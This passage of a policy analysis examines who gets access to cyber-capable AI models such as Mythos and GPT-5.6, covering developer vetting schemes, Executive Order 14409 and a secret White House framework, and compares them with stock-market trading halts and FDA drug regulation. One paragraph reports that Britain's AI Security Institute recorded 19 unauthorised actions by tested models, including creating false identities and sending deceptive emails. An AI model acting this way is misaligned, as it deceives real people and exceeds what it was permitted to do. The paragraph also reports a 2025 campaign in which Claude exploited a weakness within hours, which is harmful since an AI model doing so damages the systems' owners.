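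That test favours large organisations, which makes sense when places are scarce. Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, and when a big software supplier repairs a flaw, all its customers benefit. A rural hospital could therefore gain from Glasswing without joining it. But a supplier's repair doesn't fix a network that the hospital has set up badly itself, and a hospital serving 20,000 people would not have met the test for joining.

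In June, Anthropic was still working on a formal procedure for admitting Mythos users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying the company for access. It also pointed out that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models too dangerous to sell openly. Some launch partners had close business ties to Anthropic, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which supply it with computing power. A neutral judge would probably have chosen those three anyway, because so much of the world's software runs on their products. Commercial ties matter more in choosing among security firms of similar quality, where access could decide which one wins customers.

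Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the true number were 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members would be one in a thousand. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A defender who had to wait from June to October therefore lost four months of a short head start.

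### Applying to Anthropic or OpenAI

By October, security teams could apply for Mythos-class models through a formal scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. It has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses.
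- Specialized Access is for teams that run such tests on the most critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at each step. A testing company can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw, a condition that depends more on skill than size. A small firm without such a credit needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and an example of recent work. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

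Anthropic also publishes general grounds for refusal. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) mentions organisations whose identity the company can't confirm, those whose main business isn't defence, and those in places where someone might compel them to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or the police.

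Anthropic emails applicants a decision but does not promise to tell them which ground it was based on. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The guidance provides no appeal to anyone outside the company, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Reapplying is a reasonable remedy when a document was missing, but it works poorly when Anthropic has misjudged what a firm does, because the same company reviews the case again.

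OpenAI was already vetting security researchers in the spring and giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. The Stack reports that in August the company introduced two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and accepts individuals, who need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Daybreak Red allows authorised attacks for testing and accepts applications only from organisations. Its members can use models trained specially for security work, though the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

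OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't define that last factor, which could favour famous firms over obscure ones that do equally careful work. It gives no target time for decisions. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission, though revenue could still influence the list in less direct ways.

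At the end of November, Daybreak Blue left the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra in place, so an independent researcher could not apply for fewer refusals on OpenAI's strongest general model. On paper, individuals had better access at Anthropic, whose lowest tier included Mythos 5.2 with safeguards adjusted to the tier. Both companies also subsidise some users. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, infrastructure operators and maintainers of open-source software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers.

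### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Several of the order's provisions affect who may use a model.

Section 3(a) requires officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Publishing the tests would reveal which abilities the government fears most, but secrecy makes it hard for a developer to predict whether its next model will be covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

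Under section 3(b), a developer can voluntarily give the government early access to examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model well after the partners do. If a developer used all 30 days and then ran a two-week trial with partners, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did.

The same section lets developers "collaborate" with the government to choose trusted partners for early access. It does not specify who decides if they disagree. In practice, that would depend on what else officials could do to a developer that refused to agree.

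Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises officials to require a licence or advance clearance for new models. The clause does not limit powers they have under other laws, and section 5(a) preserves every department's existing legal powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls such actions a stark contradiction of the order. They contradict the voluntary approach that the order advertised, but not the wording of section 3(c).

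Under Section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court. An organisation that officials kept off a list would need another law to sue under.

Section 2(c) of the order separately directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Organisations like these did not meet Anthropic's 100-million-person test.

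Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme through this order, because it would have needed authority from Congress and the order invokes none. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

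### GPT-5.6 and the disputed "green light"

In June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to limit a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

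OpenAI released the model on 26 June to around 20 organisations, which it did not name. Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), customers first needed government clearance. Officials could have vetoed OpenAI's choices only under the second account. In its announcement, OpenAI also objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, saying that it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others.

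The Commerce Department's CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI made the model public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that any such permission was "required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

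The official was probably right about the law but misleading about what happened in practice. OpenAI wanted to launch but waited until officials were satisfied, having just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the order had created an involuntary preapproval regime. Fear may not fully explain the delay, however, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

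In mid-July, CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would give officials a larger role. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, a central government body would have to approve partners before a developer included them in a launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) presents the change as already in force for both Glasswing and Daybreak. Both articles rely on CNBC's anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

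### The framework nobody could read

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time. It briefed selected companies the next day and decided not to publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They say it covers closed models, which users can reach only through a developer's service, if the models have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.

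Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. One practical reason is that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. But the exclusion also covers the open Chinese models that worry Washington most, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

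Smaller developers also complained that customers might prefer models that look government-approved, and that a company that had not seen the rules could not easily seek that status. Semafor reported fears that such companies would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. The framework could therefore give large developers an advantage even if officials never intended one. Companies outside the framework, however, avoid a review of up to 30 days, which could help them catch up.

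Organisations hoping to become trusted partners faced similar uncertainty. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on both the left and the right wanted the framework published. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, who had access to it or which models it covered.

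By early December, Anthropic and the US government shared decisions about who could join the top tier of Anthropic's access scheme. Anthropic's guidance says that it reviews every application for this tier, Specialized Access, "in collaboration with the US government". Existing Glasswing members moved into it without new approval for current models. Anthropic doesn't describe a government role in decisions on the two lower tiers, and OpenAI's guidance doesn't mention one for Daybreak, though either company might consult officials privately. This government role is more limited than Constantin's account of July suggests.

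### How the lists compare

| | Anthropic's verification programme | OpenAI's Daybreak | US government selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published for each tier, with examples of evidence | General factors published | Unpublished in mid-October |
| Reasons | General grounds for refusal published | No published list of grounds | Names of GPT-5.6's first customers undisclosed |
| Time to admit a user | Target of two days or two weeks; none for the top tier | No target | No published target |
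| Foreign users | Some admitted; local law counts in the assessment | Governments can apply | Allies' status unclear |
| Smaller users | Individuals can join the lowest tier | Individuals can join Blue | Order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities |

Anthropic's scheme is the clearest for applicants, and even partial criteria help a firm see what it lacks. The speed figures are only targets, and Anthropic admits that Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Neither developer's guidance says how many applicants are refused or how often they later succeed, so outsiders can't estimate how many genuine defenders the lists exclude.

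Government involvement probably adds time, since the tier that requires it is the one with no target time. But applicants in that tier want to test the most dangerous techniques on the most important systems, so a careful company would take longer to review them even without government involvement.

Foreign allies had particular reason to prefer the companies' lists. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that month, so Britain either regained access quickly or never lost it completely. Nolan reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the models against real people and organisations, such as creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19.

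Those results support giving allied testers access, since an American-only list might have left such behaviour undiscovered for longer. They also show that a trusted, well-meaning user can still cause harm. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off important safeguards, and later began building tighter controls. Vetting an applicant's identity and motives would not have prevented this, so a good list also needs conditions on how members use a model.

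Developers can set conditions on access more precisely than officials can. They know which requests their safeguards block, can relax some of them for one group of users, and can watch what that group does next. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data for this purpose. A government that controls only the list of names can either admit an organisation or exclude it.

Governments can better judge who most needs protection. An agency that deals with water companies may know that an obscure one supplies a military base, or that a small bank processes payments for a whole region. The developer may never have heard of either. Officials could also include organisations that have no staff to complete an application, as section 2(c) of the order seems to intend.

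Officials also answer to voters, at least in principle, while executives at Anthropic and OpenAI do not. But voters can't judge a list whose rules and members they haven't seen. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner works, imagines the administration secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. It offers no evidence that this happened, but argues that the public would have no way to find out. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, has argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reports. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would allow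 some of that scrutiny without revealing the classified tests.

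## Trading halts in securities markets

The rules for stopping trading on American stock exchanges are public and specify exact percentages and times to the second, whereas the White House kept its framework for reviewing AI models secret. Brokers and exchanges carry out most of these interruptions automatically. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the markets, writes or approves the rules beforehand and has its own, slower emergency power.

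| Safeguard | Who applies it | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before an order | The broker | An order that looks mistaken or exceeds a financial limit | The order never reaches the market |
| Price band | Exchanges | A sudden move in one share, of 5% for most large companies | 15 seconds, then a five-minute pause |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All exchanges together | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 index in one day | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |
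| Trading suspension | The SEC | The SEC's judgment that investors need protection | Up to ten business days |

### How each safeguard works

The fastest check happens before an order reaches the market. Brokers send orders to exchanges for their customers or for themselves, and some also let customers send orders directly through the broker's connection. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which makes the broker responsible for all these orders. The broker's systems must block orders that look mistaken or that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. If a customer has a limit of $1 million and $900,000 of orders outstanding, the system must reject another order for $200,000. The broker chooses the limits, but its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

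Exchanges limit how suddenly a share's price can move, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The LULD Plan website gives the current figures. A large company's shares priced above $3 may not trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the past five minutes. For most smaller companies' shares above $3, the limit is 10 percent. Cheaper shares have wider limits, and the limits for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

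Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes. The price band then runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If a burst of selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $23.75, trading enters a "limit state" that lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares offered at $23.75 in that time, or the sellers cancel their offers, trading continues as normal. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the shares pauses trading in them on every market for five minutes, and may extend the pause by another five.

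The band moves with the price. If the average drifts down to $24.40, the new band runs from $23.18 to $25.62. A share can therefore lose a fifth of its value in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. The exchanges only have to notice that the price has moved unusually fast, not decide what the company is worth.

Most limit states end without a trading pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. The median day had 37 pauses. The committee concluded that the price bands needed no adjustment, but it represents the organisations that run the scheme, and a count of pauses doesn't show whether the pauses helped. SEC staff who studied the scheme's introduction found data suggesting that it had not reduced "clearly erroneous" trades, which are trades at prices far out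 of line with the market.

Circuit breakers for the whole market work on the same principle but compare prices over a longer period. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its close on the previous day. If it closed at 5,000, trading stops across the market for 15 minutes when the index falls to 4,650, and again at 4,350. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, but a fall to 4,000 at any time closes the markets for the rest of the day.

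Regulators have changed their minds about how sensitive these breakers should be. In 1998, exchanges worried that early halts might set off panic selling, because people hurry to sell when they fear the market is about to close. *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* (Los Angeles Times) reported that the SEC let them raise the first trigger from a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index to a fall of about 900 points. Market-wide halts have remained rare. *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work* (Burrows, 2020) notes that the halt of 9 March 2020 was the first since 1997, and that another followed three days later.

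The SEC uses its own judgment, rather than a formula, to decide when to suspend trading. The law, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *U.S. SEC Halts Trading in 3 Penny Stocks Tied to Cryptocurrency* (2018), lets it "summarily" suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days. Typical grounds are doubts about a company's public statements or signs of share price manipulation. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on suspensions, the agency gives no warning, partly to protect its investigations and to avoid harming companies that it decides not to suspend. It accepts that a suspension often makes the price collapse, which hurts existing shareholders who may have done nothing wrong.

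In September 2025, the SEC suspended trading in QMMM Holdings, a digital marketing company, after its shares had risen nearly 1,000 percent in less than three weeks. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) counts 14 such suspensions of companies based in Asia by late February. In nearly every case, the exchanges then imposed a further halt with no end date. An expiry date on a government order gives limited protection if a private body can continue the restriction indefinitely. Similarly, an AI developer could keep its model offline after a government order expired because it was worried about a new one.

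### Self-regulation under public supervision

The exchanges share their supervisory work with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit body that oversees American brokers. FINRA inspects its members, writes rules for them and can punish them. The SEC supervises FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA also checks whether brokers obey rules the SEC wrote. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA expects firms to test their financial controls periodically, so that the chief executive has some basis for the annual certificate.

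FINRA and the exchanges also propose market-wide rules. FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan* notes that they filed the original plan for price bands, which the SEC then approved. This arrangement suits a technical subject because the people who run the trading systems know what the systems can do, but it also lets them design the rules that constrain their own business.

The newest change is the use of price bands overnight, which some exchanges with permission to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, expect to begin on 6 December 2026. They proposed the bands on 27 May, and the SEC approved them ten weeks later in its *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Overnight bands sit 20 percent beyond the closing price or the last evening trade, whichever gives more room. If a share closes at $25 and last trades at $26 in the evening, it can move between $20 and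 $31.20 that night. A share that reaches a band isn't paused automatically, but the exchange that lists it can halt it until the night session ends.

The exchanges must collect evidence on how this works and propose a permanent version, which is a sensible way to regulate something new. But the businesses that wanted longer hours also wrote the safeguards for them, and the SEC received no public comments on the proposal. Komesar's theory predicts such silence when each small investor has little at stake in a technical rule. The exchanges say they are ready, although Clancy (2026) reports in *Lights go up on 23/5 equities trading* that technical problems could still interfere.

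FINRA's members pay for it, which raises a question about its independence, much as staff moving between agencies and industry raises one about public regulators. The SEC's supervision reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the SEC relies on FINRA for much of what it knows about brokers.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices more than 60 percent away from what they had been moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

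The exchanges reversed much of the damage that day. As the markets closed, their officials agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. that was priced at least 60 percent away from the last price before the crash, according to SEC testimony. This canceled trades in 286 securities. Someone who had sold at 55 percent below the earlier price got nothing back, but the exchanges could apply the standard within hours.

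Explaining the crash took much longer. The SEC worked on this with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price). Schapiro and Gensler (2010) note in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that staff published preliminary findings after 12 days. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the full report 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, stresses in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit. Traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce when one firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion.

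The SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for single shares in June 2010, before it had that explanation, as a later SEC *Investor Bulletin* on market volatility recounts. It could do this because a pause triggered by price works whatever caused the price to move. The present bands took longer, as the exchanges filed their plan in April 2011 and the SEC approved it on 31 May 2012, along with changes to the market-wide breakers. The SEC had proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January 2010, so the crash can't have prompted that rule, though it may have helped its adoption in November.

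### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012, one of its technicians installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that the eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the counter this code used to detect when an order was complete, so the old code kept sending orders without limit when the new system accidentally switched it on.

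On 1 August, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the faulty system, so engineers tried to repair it while it was running. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

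Knight was subject to Rule 15c3-5, which had first taken effect a year earlier. Its chief executive had signed a certificate for 2012, but the SEC found it defective. The legal duty to have controls didn't ensure that they worked, and the SEC didn't publish its findings until 14 months after the losses. Price limits would have been an unreliable backup, because Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent in only 75 of the 154 stocks, and some of those moves may have been too gradual to trigger a pause.

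WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the case as the first enforcement action under the rule and advises other brokers to check whether they have the same weaknesses. FINRA later issued guidance on supervising automated trading, and the SEC approved a requirement that people who design trading algorithms register. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its trading loss. If the risk of losing $460 million had not made the firm prepare, a slightly larger fine probably wouldn't have either. This incentive is weaker for AI developers because the victims of a hacking campaign bear most of the harm.

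### The halts of 24 August 2015

Automatic pauses can themselves cause problems. On the morning of 24 August 2015, during a worldwide sell-off, American exchanges imposed 1,278 trading halts, about 35 times the number on a median day in 2025. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that about 85 percent of the day's halts affected exchange-traded funds.

Such a fund owns a collection of shares, and people can trade it like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the shares inside it and sell those shares. That morning, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards against a crash had kept nearly half of the underlying shares from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Without those prices, traders struggled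 to value the funds. Many funds fell steeply, which triggered pauses in their trading as well.

The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports the SEC's finding that opening procedures and trading rules made the problem worse. These can't explain all of it, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although its holdings are listed on Nasdaq, not in New York. The sell-off would have caused many halts anyway, but nobody can know how many, since the morning can't be repeated without the safeguards.

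Exchanges had also differed in when and how they responded. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) describes their later effort to align these procedures. A pause that is harmless for one share can disrupt other things that depend on that share. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software similarly depended on the model when it went offline.

### The tips about Bernard Madoff

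Fraud may not cause a sudden price movement that an exchange could detect. Bernard Madoff's investment firm reported profits on trades it had never made and paid earlier investors with later investors' money, a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in December 2008. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* mentions findings that the firm may have made none of its claimed trades in 13 of the scheme's roughly 20 years.

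The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme and testified to the Senate (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). He concluded in his report that the SEC had received "more than ample information" in complaints (quoted in beSpacific, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*). Cydney Posner counts six detailed complaints in *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*. At least one whistleblower says he repeatedly warned the agency that Madoff's returns were impossible.

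The SEC opened inquiries into Madoff but never carried out a thorough and competent one. A real share trade has another party and leaves records outside the firm that made it, so staff could have asked independent record-keepers whether Madoff's trades existed. Their failure to settle that question suggests they lacked skill, or lacked the determination to pursue a well-known financier. Corruption is less likely, because Kotz found no evidence that financial or other improper ties to Madoff influenced their work.

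Under proposals to give agencies more of what developers know, an agency could receive a developer's logs and still fail to act on them, as the SEC did with its complaints and Knight did with its emails. The agency would also need people who can test a suspicion and someone with a duty to decide by a set date what to do about it.

### Why AI misuse has no price band

Circuit breakers for AI would need a substitute for price. Everyone in a market sees the same price, so the SEC can approve a 5 percent limit and any exchange can apply it in the same way. AI misuse has no shared measure of this kind. A classifier's score is one developer's private estimate, and another company's classifier may score the same request differently. An account's requests per minute can be counted, but a network defender running an automated test may send as many as an attacker.

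A five-minute pause also resolves more in a market than it would in an AI service. While trading in a share stops, buyers and sellers can read the news and submit new orders, which help to show whether the fall was a mistake. Pausing a suspicious account produces no comparable evidence, so somebody has to investigate. That took Anthropic ten days in September 2025, and a harmless user may lose access until the investigation ends. A paused share also stops trading on every exchange at once, whereas a suspected user can switch to another company's model or to an open one.

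Failing to halt is also worse with AI than with shares. Exchanges could cancel the absurd trades of 6 May 2010 the same day, but nobody can undo the theft of a database. Loveless's argument that access to Fable 5 should stop before the technical review is therefore stronger than it would be for shares.

The SEC's suspensions resemble decisions about AI misuse more closely than the automatic pauses do, because they also depend on judging hidden conduct from incomplete evidence. They are much slower than the pauses. QMMM's shares had been climbing for weeks when the SEC stopped trading in them, even though the price was public throughout. American markets respond within seconds where the SEC and the exchanges could agree on a numerical threshold in advance, but their record gives little reason to expect similar speed from an agency that has to work out what somebody intended.

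## Drug approval, safety monitoring and withdrawal

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines. *New drugs*, a section of the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to ship a new drug between states without an approval in effect. The drug therefore stays off the market if the FDA does nothing, whereas under Executive Order 14409 an AI developer can release its model unless officials act.

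Drug approval rules make companies pay for evidence about their drugs. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, and sends the results to the FDA. The agency aims to decide on ordinary applications in about ten months and urgent ones in about six.

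### The 30-day window for clinical trials

Unlike drug sales, drug trials in people can begin without the FDA's explicit permission. Under the rule in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, a company may start a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or stop the trial. The looser rule makes sense because an early trial exposes a small number of closely watched volunteers to the drug, whereas an approval may expose millions of people.

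A hold takes effect before any appeal. When the FDA was writing these rules, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied, in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations, Part 3*, that its procedures had to suit reviewers who have little time to decide. The company can ask the FDA to lift the hold, and the agency must answer in writing within 30 days, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date*. With a similar deadline, Anthropic would have known when to expect an answer about Fable 5, although that whole dispute lasted less than 30 days.

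Companies complain that even early trials start too slowly. A report from the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health legislation, found that these trials can begin up to three times faster in countries with simpler oversight than in the United States. It proposed a voluntary pilot scheme for low-risk trials, modelled on Australia's scheme.

### What companies must report afterwards

Once a drug is on sale, its manufacturer must keep looking for harm. The federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) requires the manufacturer to review information from any source, including foreign patients and scientific journals. If a side effect is serious and not on the drug's label, the company must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days of learning of it. It sends other reports every quarter for three years, then every year. *Other postmarketing reports* (eCFR) requires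 companies to report some problems with drugs already in distribution within three working days.

Several details of the 15-day rule would suit reporting of AI misuse. A drug company must report an event whether or not it believes the drug was responsible, so it can't wait to settle the cause. Filing a report doesn't count as admitting fault, which removes one reason to stay silent. The company identifies each patient by a code instead of a name, and an AI developer could similarly describe an attack without identifying the user. A company that fails to keep records or make reports can lose approval for the drug and all its income from it, whereas a fine may cost it very little.

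A fifteen-day reporting deadline would still be far too slow to stop an attack in progress. In the 2025 hacking campaign, Claude needed only hours to find and exploit a weakness. Reports on that schedule are better suited to finding patterns across many cases, which is also what the FDA mainly uses them for.

Side-effect reports work poorly when a drug increases the rate of a condition that is already common. A doctor who treats a heart attack in a 65-year-old has little reason to suspect the patient's painkiller, because the case isn't unusual. Detecting the excess requires comparing people who took the drug with similar people who didn't.

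### How often problems appear, and how late

Testing before approval misses many dangers because too few people take part. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 percent chance of including even one such case.

Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a drug's label) and the agency's public safety announcements. At least one of these affected 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

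Few new drugs are withdrawn. *How safe are new drugs?* cites an American figure of 16 withdrawals among 548 new drugs (2.9 percent) and finds a rate of 4.2 percent in Canada. New warnings can take years to appear. A study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction.

A drug may need a later warning even if approving it was the right decision. The warning may show that monitoring worked, or that the FDA knowingly accepted uncertainty because patients had no good alternative. The agency does this openly through accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. Of 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 36 later had a safety action, according to *Postmarket Safety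 Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. A person dying of cancer might reasonably accept a risk that someone with a mild headache would not.

Deadlines seem to affect the quality of decisions. Since 1992, companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has committed to target dates for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more than five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Downing and colleagues studied a later group of drugs and found that those approved close to the deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs.

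Reviewers may rush as a deadline approaches, or difficult applications may take longer and so be decided near the end. Downing and colleagues also found fewer problems among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which fits the second explanation, since easy cases finish early. Either way, an approval on the last permitted day deserves closer monitoring than most. The same could be true of an AI model that officials clear on day 29 of a 30-day review.

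### Vioxx and Makena

In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older ones. In 2000, a large trial sponsored by Merck found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out.

At the time, the FDA could not order a company to change a drug's label and had to negotiate instead. Vioxx's label carried no warning about heart risks until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a second trial compared it with a placebo. In that trial, about 15 in every 1,000 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event each year, compared with about 8 in every 1,000 on the placebo.

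Merck acted within about a week of learning this result, without being ordered to. But it had known of the earlier, ambiguous warning sign for four years and had kept selling a very profitable drug. It moved quickly only once the evidence was clear. The FDA was slow too, partly because it had few options between a negotiated warning and a full withdrawal. In 2007, Congress gave it the power to order safety changes to labels and to require further studies.

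Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long removal can take when the manufacturer resists. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 on condition that the company ran a confirmatory trial, which by March 2019 had shown no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and a hearing was held two years later. The final decision came in April 2023, four years after the trial result, and women continued to receive the drug in the meantime.

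The law gives manufacturers substantial protection against losing an approval. eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* lists the permitted grounds, such as new evidence that a drug is unsafe, a lack of substantial evidence that it works, or an untrue statement in the application. The company receives notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The FDA can also ask the company to waive the hearing and withdraw the drug voluntarily, which is much quicker if the company agrees. These protections make mistaken withdrawals less likely, but a company can also use them to keep selling a drug that is unsafe or ineffective.

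### The "imminent hazard" power

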